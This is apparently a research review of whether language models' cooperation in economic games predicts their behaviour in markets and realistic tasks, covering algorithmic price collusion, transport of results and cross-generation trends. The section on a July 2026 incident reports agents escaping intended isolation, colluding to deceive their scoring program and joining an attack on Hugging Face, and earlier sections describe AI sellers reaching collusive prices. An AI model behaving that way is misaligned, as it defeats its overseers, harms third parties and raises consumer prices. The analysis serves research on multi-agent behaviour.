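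The pattern across markets is more informative than the average. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 per cent compared with markets where no station adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues reported 28 per cent for markets with two stations. Weaker competition explains this pattern more easily than better demand forecasting, which should also help stations without competitors.

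The stations also reacted similarly to the simulated agents. In markets where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The study therefore confirms that pricing software can soften competition in a real market, and that the effect depends on rivals using it too, but it leaves open whether the software learned to collude by trial and error. Assad and colleagues could not observe which algorithm a station used, so the software may have been following a programmer's rule to match every price cut. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same product. If so, the supplier could have used data from all of them to coordinate their prices, which is different from two independent programs learning to retaliate.

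The estimates also depend on having identified the adopters correctly. A brand that introduced software might have changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of those changes. The petrol market also favours collusion, because prices are public and every station can see a rival's cut at once, as the simulated sellers could. The result is therefore weaker evidence about markets where firms negotiate prices in private.

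### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the same simulated market. In each period, a program sent each copy its production cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes to itself from the previous period. The prompt's stated goal was the highest long-run profit. It did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer.

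Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. One repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopolist. Models given the first prompt also said, when asked, that undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

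Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes to find out why prices stayed high. Sentences that mentioned price wars were mostly about avoiding them, and about 60 per cent came from models given the prompt that produced the higher prices. The researchers then reset the runs to early periods, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Across about 3,000 resets, prices were substantially higher than without the change.

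This shows that such notes can raise prices, which analyzing the notes alone could not have shown, but it doesn't show that they explain most of the effect. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences contained "price war" or "pricing war", so concern about price wars played a small part in the original runs unless the models described it in other words.

Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues count any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. Calvano and colleagues also require a scheme of reward and punishment that makes high prices worthwhile. The GPT-4 sellers tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases, though the effect faded over several periods. But some charged more than a monopolist would, and both sellers would then have earned more by charging less, so their high prices were not always the result of good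 strategy.

Later work suggests that the result extends beyond GPT-4. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that it also holds for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning, when the sellers use different algorithms, and in auctions. *Institutional AI* aims to replicate a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose quantities instead of prices and divided the market by specialising in different products, without communicating directly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) extends this research to markets in which sellers use different language models.

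### Whether these results apply to language models

A Q-learning seller's strategy comes from the profits it has earned in one market, while a language model's comes largely from text. If the two behave alike, it may be for different reasons, so a change that affects one may not affect the other.

In the pricing experiments, Q-learning agents and GPT-4 agents both reached high prices in the same market without being told to collude. But the strongest objections to the Q-learning result, that it took hundreds of thousands of periods and required costly random exploration, do not apply to language models. GPT-4 needed at most 300 periods and no such exploration. An analyst who accepted the Q-learning result but dismissed it as too slow to matter would have underestimated language-model sellers.

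The two kinds of agent also differ in how they behave with unfamiliar rivals. Collusion between Q-learning sellers mostly broke down when they met a new rival. The GPT-4 sellers had no shared history, so whatever discouraged them from undercutting was already present when they met. It probably came from their training, but Fish and colleagues say that what in the training causes it is still an open question.

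Q-learning sellers and language models also responded differently to discounting. The Q-learning sellers' profit gain shrank as the weight on future profit fell, as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues found that language models still charged high prices when prompted to discount the future. The comparison is loose, because a sentence in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than a parameter that enters every update. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 played the Prisoner's Dilemma the same way whatever the chance of another round.

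Calvano and colleagues suggest that regulators could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a replica of the firm's market. This suits a Q-learning seller that has finished learning, because its table shows what it would do in every situation. A language model has no such table, and two harmless-looking prompts can lead it to charge quite different prices, so a test under one prompt is weak evidence of how the same model would set prices under another.

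The division between the two kinds of agent isn't fixed, however. Developers already use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models, usually to make their answers more satisfying to people. If a firm also trained a model on the profits from its own market, the model's prices would depend more on what had been profitable there, and the Q-learning results would become a better guide to its behavior. Fish and colleagues did not test this, since they never used the profits in their experiment to train the model.

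## Whether behaviour in simple games predicts behaviour in realistic tasks

A firm that plans to deploy a language model wants to know how it will behave at work, but an experimenter can usually report only how it behaved in a game. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim set out when an experimental result from one setting can be applied to another. They observe that researchers usually list threats, or reasons a result might fail elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would hold. Akata and colleagues, for example, named a threat when they listed the restriction to two players and two moves as a limitation. The corresponding assumption, that adding a player or a move makes no difference to whether GPT-4 forgives, is much easier to dispute.

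### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect in both cities on people of the same age, one can take the result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

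Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means someone imposes the treatment x instead of observing who takes it. The asterisk marks quantities in New York.

The formula also fits games if x is the use of a particular model, y is cooperation and z is the kind of encounter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cooperates 90 per cent of the time in open-ended encounters and 20 per cent of the time in a known last round. In a market where 80 per cent of dealings are open-ended and the rest are known to be the last, it would cooperate 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent of the time. If only 30 per cent were open-ended, it would cooperate 41 per cent of the time. An observer comparing the two markets might conclude that the model's disposition had changed, although its cooperation rate for each kind of encounter is the same in both.

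This works only if, for each value of z, the model cooperates at the same rate in the market as in the game, so z has to include every difference between the two settings that affects cooperation. The experiments on payoffs, memory, wording and language already suggest several. Ten differences with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, and the experimenter needs a cooperation rate for every combination that occurs in the market. There is no measured rate to put into the formula for a situation that none of the games include, such as a partner threatening to go to court.

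Researchers can also get the wrong answer by measuring a stand-in for the relevant difference. In a second version of the medical example, they record language skills instead of age. Language skills don't change the treatment's effect, but they are correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score will tend to differ in age and may respond differently. The effect at a given skill level therefore doesn't carry over from one city to the other.

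Something similar could happen with last rounds. Suppose the experimenter sorts dealings by whether the prompt labels them "final". Nothing ever follows a final round in the game, but half of the "final" orders in the market are only the last under the current contract. The model detects this and treats those orders as open-ended, so it cooperates in 55 per cent of "final" orders instead of 20 per cent. Its overall rate in the market with few open-ended dealings would then be 65.5 per cent, not the 41 per cent given by the formula.

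The weights may also depend on the model. A purchasing agent that defects often could lose its long-term suppliers and be left with one-off deals. If this changed the market's split from 80/20 to 50/50, cooperation would fall from 76 to 55 per cent, even though the model still behaved as measured. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must then describe the setting after the treatment, written P*(z | do(x)). Here the treatment is deploying the model, so a survey of the market beforehand may not supply the right weights.

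To work out which formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it is the same in both. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the settings, because two diagrams that require different formulas can fit the same data equally well. A researcher who has to mark every mechanism learns nothing about the new setting from the experiment and must study it from scratch.

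Nobody knows enough about why language models cooperate to fill in such a diagram with much confidence. A more practical approach is to measure the same models in games and in realistic tasks, and check whether the game results predict the task results.

### Six games and a team of scientists

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models come from twelve families and have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model played six games 50 times each, normally with two groups of five players over five rounds. The researchers scored each model by its average choice in each game and call the six scores its cooperative profile.

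| Game | What each player chooses | Best for everyone | Equilibrium used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort from 0 to 10; the payoff is twice the lowest effort of any player, minus one's own | 10 | 0 |
| Common pool | How many tokens to take from a pool of 100; what remains triples and all share it | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, followed by a chance to pay 1 token to cost a group member 2 | 0 | 10 |
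| Collective risk | How much to pay per round towards a joint target; if the players miss it, they lose all savings with probability one half | About 1 | 0 |
| O-Ring | How much to withdraw from a shared pool, at one's own expense, to do good work | 6 | 0 |
| Public goods | How many of 10 tokens to put in the group's pool | 10 | 0 |

Larger models played slightly closer to the group's optimum. On a scale from 0 (the optimum) to 1 (the equilibrium), a tenfold increase in size moved a model by about 0.06. Theory-of-mind prompting, which encourages a model to consider what the other players believe and intend, moved it by 0.035. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference. The choice of game mattered far more. In the weakest-link game, 64 per cent of results were near the optimum, compared with 0.5 per cent in the common-pool game.

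Kumar and colleagues then had four teams of two or three agents analyse a dataset and write a scientific report on it. One team prepared the data, the next built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the last wrote the report. The agents could run code, read each other's files, send messages and ask an earlier team to redo its work. All the agents shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which they spent by generating text. If it ran out, the report stayed unfinished. The datasets covered animal populations, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources.

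The researchers sampled 3,473 combinations of model and conditions and ran 17,388 simulations. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports for accuracy (whether they found the true patterns in the data), quality (rigour and presentation) and completeness (how many of the seven expected sections had real content). The next table shows how much a report's 0-to-1 grade differs between two models that are one standard deviation apart on a game score. The regression controls for the other game scores, three capability benchmarks, model size, whether the model reasons at length before answering, and the task conditions.

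| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link: more effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: more taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Common pool with sanctions: more taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: more paid | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-Ring: more withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: more given | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

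Kumar and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models which coordinate well in games and invest in team production write better reports on all three measures. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and of lower quality. Models that gave more in the public goods game did worse on accuracy and completeness. Only the O-Ring withdrawal score has the same sign for all three measures, and it is the hardest score to interpret.

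### What the game scores measure

In the O-Ring game, players pay 1 point for each unit they withdraw from a shared 200-unit pool and use the units to do better work, so withdrawal is less greedy than it sounds. The quality of a player's work is its withdrawal divided by 10. Each group of five produces 1,000 times the product of its members' qualities, times the fraction of the pool that remains. If both groups produce at least 50, each player earns 20 points minus what it withdrew. When all ten players withdraw 6, each group produces about 54 and everyone earns 14. When all withdraw 5, each group produces only 23, the project fails and everyone loses 5.

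If the others withdraw 6, a player who withdraws only 5 reduces its group's output to about 46, and the whole project fails. Withdrawing 6 is therefore an equilibrium as well as the optimum, and the game resembles Stag Hunt more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Withdrawing more contributes to the project up to 6, but beyond that it is mostly waste and can harm the other group. If one group withdraws 10 each and the other 6 each, the second group's output falls to about 47 and nobody gets the reward.

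The regression fits a single straight line, so it treats an increase from 2 to 4 the same as an increase from 8 to 10. Kumar and colleagues attribute the result partly to overuse of shared resources and partly to disengagement from the team, which are opposite faults in this game. The association between withdrawing more and writing worse reports could still be useful for screening models, but it is not yet a finding about cooperation.

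The two common-pool scores come from nearly the same game, but their coefficients for quality are large and opposite, at +0.651 and −0.520. Regressions often produce such pairs when two predictors are too similar to separate. For a model that takes one standard deviation more in both versions, the predicted difference in quality is only 0.13, the sum of the two coefficients. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game scores without using the report grades, the coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum changed only to 0.16.

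Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast between the two versions as a sign that sensitivity to punishment matters. They may be right, but the models that kept taking tokens despite possible sanctions wrote more complete and slightly more accurate reports, which is not what we would expect if respecting sanctions made a model a good teammate.

A model can also score well without understanding the game. Several small models chose numbers close to 10 nearly everywhere. In the weakest-link game they put in almost maximal effort, which counts as ideal coordination. They also took almost everything from the common pool, which counts as selfishness, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round towards a target that needed about 1. A preference for large numbers would explain all three results.

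The instructions also contain mistakes. The published prompt for the public goods game gives the group eight members instead of five, which lowers the stated return to the giver from 0.4 to 0.25 per token. The prompt for the sanctions game divides the tripled pool among eight players instead of ten. The equilibria stay the same, but a model that calculated carefully would have used the wrong payoffs.

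### How much evidence 41 models provide

Each model has the same six game scores in every simulation, so running more simulations with it gives a better estimate of how that model performs but hardly any new evidence on whether cooperative models perform better. The sample size for that question is the number of models, which is 41. The regression uses eleven characteristics of each model to explain the grades, including the six game scores and five others covering capability, size and reasoning. With so many predictors and so few models, some predictors will fit well by chance.

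The reported margins of error don't reflect this. Kumar and colleagues allowed for unexplained differences between models when they analysed the games, but not when they analysed the reports, so the second analysis treats 3,473 conditions as independent. If a tenth of the unexplained variation in grades comes from such differences, then with about 85 conditions per model, the margins of error should be roughly three times as wide. The O-Ring results would still hold after this correction, but the link between weakest-link effort and accuracy could be zero.

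A prediction should also be tested on models that were not used to fit it. The whole regression, including the capability scores and the type of task, accounts for 30 per cent of the variation in accuracy, 53 per cent in quality and 29 per cent in completeness, but only in the models it was fitted to. Kumar and colleagues report no test on held-out models. They could leave out one model family at a time, predict its grades from the other families, and compare the errors with those from capability scores alone. Leaving out single models would be too easy a test, because other models from the same family would still be in the data.

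The study tested the same models with and without theory-of-mind prompting, so this comparison doesn't depend on having many models. The prompting brought play closer to the optimum in the games. In the scientific tasks, it raised completeness by 0.023, had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality, and didn't noticeably change how files passed between teams. The effect in the games was already small, so a small effect in the scientific tasks is unsurprising. Still, most of the benefit disappeared in the study's only test of whether a change that increased cooperation in the games also helped in the scientific tasks.

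The grades are moderately reliable. Kumar and colleagues had a second language model from a different developer grade 1,239 of the conditions. The two judges' grades correlated at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness, but only 0.59 for accuracy. In a sample of 50 reports, the main judge differed from human experts by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This makes the grades for individual reports very noisy, but matters less for averages over many reports. The datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew the right answers, but real data may contain complications that make a different kind of teamwork more effective.

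The science task also gave the agents no reason to defect, because they shared a goal and a budget, and none gained individually by saving effort or spending more than its share. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, such a team can fail through miscoordination but not through conflict. Even a perfect correlation would therefore not show whether the games predict what a model does when it can gain by betraying its partners.

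The main practical argument for screening models with games is speed. One round of all six games takes about 1.5 minutes, while a single run of the science task takes 10.4 minutes. Kumar and colleagues found that about 20 repetitions give a stable profile, which takes roughly as long as three runs of the task. A firm with one job in mind might learn more from the three runs. The games would be worth running if one profile could predict performance in many different jobs, but the study can't test that because it used only four versions of a single workflow.

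### Predicting one game from another

Predictions are more accurate when the settings are more alike. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. They observed a model in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios and then forecast its behaviour in held-out scenarios. The forecasts reached an average R² of 0.51, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in behaviour. The best result was 0.70. Another version of the abstract gives only that figure, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were on average.

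An R² of 0.51 is useful but leaves large errors. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the typical forecast would be off by about 21 points. The held-out scenarios also differ from the calibration scenarios in few ways, because all of them are games that the same researchers wrote, with the same kind of decision to make. The result therefore doesn't show how fast accuracy falls as scenarios become more realistic, which a firm would want to know.

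Cuhel and colleagues found that different model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, and differed markedly in how readily they forgave or exploited a partner. Each model therefore needs to be calibrated separately, because a rule learned from one family, such as "telling agents to be rational makes them defect", could get the direction of the effect wrong for another.

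*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers an underlying belief from some of a model's answers and uses it to predict the rest. In one test, the researchers held out every question that asked for a decision and predicted the decisions from the model's answers to questions about probabilities. In another, they fitted their method on two domains and applied it to a third. Predictions were much better for more capable models, which more consistently acted when the inferred belief passed a threshold. In weaker models, the relation between belief and action was loose and noisy.

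If the decisions of more capable models depend more consistently on what they believe, researchers could ask these models probability questions about a new situation and get a fair idea of what they would do there. But this relies on the answers reflecting the beliefs the model acts on, and a model with a reason to hide its intentions might answer differently.

### Training on one game and testing on others

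Researchers can also test transfer by changing a model's behaviour in one game and checking whether its behaviour changes elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to maximise its payoff in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then compared it with the original model on three tests from psychology and economics: the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money with another; a measure of social value orientation, the weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own; and a questionnaire on narcissistic admiration and rivalry. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic.

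The questionnaire has no payoffs or moves, which makes this result more interesting than transfer between two similar games. Training on payoffs in one small game seems to have changed something broader than a habit of picking one option. In *The Memory Curse*, fine-tuning on mostly cooperative examples from one game also raised cooperation in other games. Both results suggest that developers who train an agent to win at a narrow competitive task should also check its behaviour in other settings.

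It is less clear what Jiao and colleagues' model learned. It might have become self-interested, or it might have learned to act like a selfish character whether or not this benefits it. Their three tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because both would produce the same answers. An iterated game against tit-for-tat with a high continuation probability would help, since a self-interested player would cooperate, while one that simply acts selfishly would keep defecting.

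Maxime Riché's experiment with a selfishly trained model at the Center on Long-Term Risk addresses this distinction, because it includes settings where self-interest may favour cooperation. Taylor describes a further experiment, in which Riché fine-tunes a model on examples of helping a spiteful user and acting spitefully on that user's behalf, then checks whether the model is still spiteful when nobody asks it to be. This matters for deployment because an agent can rightly bargain harshly when a client tells it to, but should not carry that harshness over to its next client. Riché's results do not appear to have been published, so for now these experiments only suggest questions worth studying.

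Some researchers already propose to rely on this kind of transfer. *LLMs as Machini Moralis* fine-tunes models on synthetic choices derived from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and aims to give pricing and negotiation agents preferences that people can interpret. Whether these preferences carry over to real negotiations depends on whether the model treats them as the same kind of situation as the game. To be sure that they do, researchers would have to measure the preferences in real negotiations.

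### What is known about people

Economists have debated a similar question about people for two decades. Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratory games may not reliably predict generosity and fairness outside the laboratory, because participants know a researcher is watching, the stakes and context are artificial, and the people who choose to take part may be unusual. Colin Camerer replied that experiments can be informative without imitating a particular field setting, and that laboratory behaviour usually generalises well in studies that closely match the laboratory and field settings.

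These positions are more compatible than they sound. In Camerer's best cases, the task, participants and incentives are similar in the lab and the field, so the transport formula would also predict success. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested whether games predict behaviour in less similar settings. They had the same people play several social preference games and then observed them in field situations where they could help or donate. Behaviour in the games poorly explained both what participants did in the field and what they reported about their past behaviour.

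Some of the obstacles to predicting people's behaviour from games are smaller for language models. An experimenter can use the same model in the laboratory and in the field, and can give it the field prompt word for word in the laboratory. Other obstacles may be larger, since small changes in wording that most people would ignore can reverse a model's choice. The human studies are therefore a reason to expect weak prediction when the game differs greatly from the task, but their correlations can't be used as estimates for models.

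Resemblance to people in a game would not solve this problem either. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models. Hundreds of players in a network played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. The researchers studied a version of Llama 4 in detail because its overall cooperation came closest to that of the human players. Like people, its copies cooperated less and less over the first rounds and then settled at a stable level.

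Individual humans and copies of the model behaved quite differently. On a regular grid, human players cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points between players, while the model's copies averaged 29 per cent with a standard deviation of only 7. The copies also responded differently from humans to what their neighbours had just done. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random, because some human participants may have played that way. This brought the simulation closer to the human results in some respects, but the decision rules remained different.

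Most studies report average behaviour, but a result carries over only if the decision rule stays the same. Two populations with the same cooperation rate can diverge when their neighbours behave differently, if one population reacts more strongly. The match in averages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested nine models and chose the one whose averages matched best.

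### Coordination that no payoff matrix contains

An incident in July 2026 shows how far real agents can move from the situations that games represent. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

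Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They worked together to deceive the program that scored them, and the attack seems to have grown out of an attempt to learn how that program worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to produce information for the rest. The figures are approximate because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that it says are often unreliable, and because its data was missing a small part of the activity.

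An agent that risks its own score to inform the others is contributing to a public good, and it would score well for cooperation in the games that Kumar and colleagues used. In this test, the same behaviour was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents cooperated against the interests of the people running the test. Even a game score that correctly predicted the cooperation would not have shown whether it would serve those interests.

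Communication is part of a game's structure, which the experimenter fixes, but in the July incident the agents changed it. A forecast based on games without communication would have been for the setting that OpenAI intended, and would have stopped applying once the agents found each other. For the forecast to hold, z would have to describe how the agents can change the setting, and a game that offers a choice between J and F gives them no opportunity to show this.

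The incident points to a weakness in using averages, although it doesn't test whether games predict behaviour. That would require game scores for the same models from before July. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that a single agent set up the message board that became the main channel. If one agent in 10,000 would do this, an experimenter who ran 50 games with ten players each would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, provided the game allowed it. Among 20,000 deployed agents, the chance that at least one does it is about 86 per cent, and the others may then join in.

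## How cooperation changes from one model generation to the next

When a firm replaces a model it has tested with a newer one, the old results may no longer apply. The broadest evidence on this comes from Affonso, who had 25 models from seven developers play the same 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Cooperation varied far more between models than coordination or strategic depth, which is the number of steps a model takes in reasoning about other players' reasoning. Averaged over ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in the coordination games and from 0.54 to 0.90 in the games that measure strategic depth. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was about 0.5 for cooperation, 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for depth.

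The contrast is large enough to hold despite some flaws in the games. One of the five depth games lets two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and pays both in full if the requests total 20 or less, but the smallest possible total is 22. The ten cooperation games include the El Farol bar game, in which people enjoy a bar only when it isn't crowded, so neither going nor staying home is the cooperative choice.

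### Developers and opponents

The published rates only weakly support Affonso's conclusion that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. Cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent among OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's, so knowing that a model comes from either company does little to predict its rate. Developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between the 25 models, but sorting them at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Dividing them into two groups, the nine frontier models and the 16 mostly cheaper ones, accounts for 36 per cent, while a random split would account for about 4 per cent.

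The frontier models also had more cooperative opponents, because only the cheaper models played each other, and several of those almost always defect. Most models cooperate mainly with opponents that have just cooperated, so a model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated and 5.1 per cent after an opponent defected. About half of its opponents' moves were cooperative, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, Haiku would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time after the first round instead of 37, and the gap between the two models would have been 17 points instead of 31.

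That calculation probably overstates the opponents' effect, because some of them defected in response to Haiku's own defections. Still, it makes Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative less certain. Opponents matter much less for GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated only 10.5 per cent of the time even after a cooperative move.

### Forecasting the next release

Affonso's headline result is that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across OpenAI's generations and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's. The OpenAI figures compare GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size tier. Within the mini tier, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 in GPT-5 Mini. Within the nano tier, it fell from 15.1 per cent in GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 in GPT-5 Nano. Both declines are steep, but the mini tier's is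 eightfold, compared with 33-fold in the headline comparison. Affonso also warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but defections would not quite double, rising from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent of moves.

OpenAI's full-size models show a different pattern, with cooperation falling from 53.7 per cent in GPT-4.1 to 23.0 per cent in GPT-5.3, then rising to 48.4 per cent in GPT-5.4. The table shows the cooperation rate that a straight line through the first two models in each series would have predicted for the third.

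| Series | First | Second | Forecast for third | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI mini (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5) | 50.3% | 38.5% | 26.7% | 6.3% |
| Google Flash (Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3% | 28.5% | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI full-size (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4) | 53.7% | 23.0% | 0% (the line falls below zero) | 48.4% |

The forecasts miss by 26 percentage points on average. Assuming that the third model would behave like the second gives an average error of 29 points, so using the trend barely improves accuracy. Guessing 39 per cent every time, the average of all 25 models, would have missed by only 20 points, although a forecaster at the time could not have known that average. If the most recent step in each series were repeated, the next mini and nano models would never cooperate and the next Flash model would cooperate 85 per cent of the time, but the record of past forecasts doesn't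 justify much confidence in either prediction.

Anthropic's frontier models were far more stable. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, cooperation rose from 69.0 to 70.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet and from 70.4 to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus. Google's update from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro was also minor by version number, but cooperation fell from 56.2 to 35.7 per cent.

The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Successive generations of Google's Flash models were increasingly likely to cooperate after an opponent cooperated, at rates of 12.5, 54.0 and 83.6 per cent. After an opponent defected, they cooperated 6.1, 11.1 and 0.3 per cent of the time, which makes the latest of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, the least forgiving.

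### The same models in another experiment

Whether newer models cooperate more or less than older ones may depend on the test. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models with their successors in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. Each model was first told that its counterpart's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. The counterpart then followed either a generous or an extortionate script. After each round, the model received a picture of the counterpart's face, which in some conditions expressed joy, regret or anger.

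In this experiment, de Melo and colleagues tested two models that Affonso also tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso found that cooperation rose by 48 percentage points from the older model to the newer one. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the older model cooperated between 43 and 57 per cent of the time and the newer one 52 per cent, so cooperation rose by at most 9 points and may have fallen slightly. OpenAI's models became more cooperative, from 42.9 per cent in GPT-4o to 54.4 per cent in GPT-5.2, whereas Affonso found the opposite trend. Affonso did not test those two models, so this comparison is looser.

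De Melo and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how likely the counterpart was to cooperate next. This may have affected their play, since Akata and colleagues got GPT-4 to take turns just by having it predict its partner's move. The scripted counterparts, the reputations and the investment story could each have affected play too. Whatever the cause, predicting Google's trend in one experiment from its trend in the other would have given a badly wrong answer.

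### What models do in the last round

Affonso found that models differ sharply in whether they defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate:

| Model | Average cooperation | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
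| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

The two Sonnet models have almost the same average cooperation, but last-round cooperation rose by 27 points from one to the next. A firm that checked only the average after upgrading would have missed the increase.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. A model that copies its opponent and ignores the round number would also be expected to produce the 57 per cent, since some of its opponents cooperate and others defect. The experiment by de Melo and colleagues separates the two kinds of opponent. With generous opponents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 55 and GPT-5.2 in none. The Gemini result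 differs from Affonso's description of the Gemini 3 family as always defecting at the end.

GPT-4o cooperated with generous counterparts in the last round 72 per cent of the time. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, average cooperation rose but last-round cooperation disappeared. Whether OpenAI's models became more cooperative depends on which of these matters for the job. The average is probably what matters for a purchasing agent with a long-term supplier, while the last round is what matters for one whose contract is about to expire.

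### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Recent models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some researchers argue that this makes them more selfish. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to give to that group's pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. In one group, each member then received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either added one token to another member's payoff or removed three. The prompt did not state a goal.

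The four models without built-in reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini at 5.4, o1-preview at 9.2, and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. The written justifications from o1-mini included explicit arguments for contributing nothing and benefiting from the others' contributions.

These models differ in much more than reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B was the most cooperative model in this experiment, but it came 21st out of 25 in Affonso's, with 19.9 per cent. The choice of models and games can therefore produce a large gap even when reasoning plays no part. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI. They gave less than the two OpenAI models without built-in reasoning, so the developer alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but OpenAI may have trained the two kinds of model differently in other respects.

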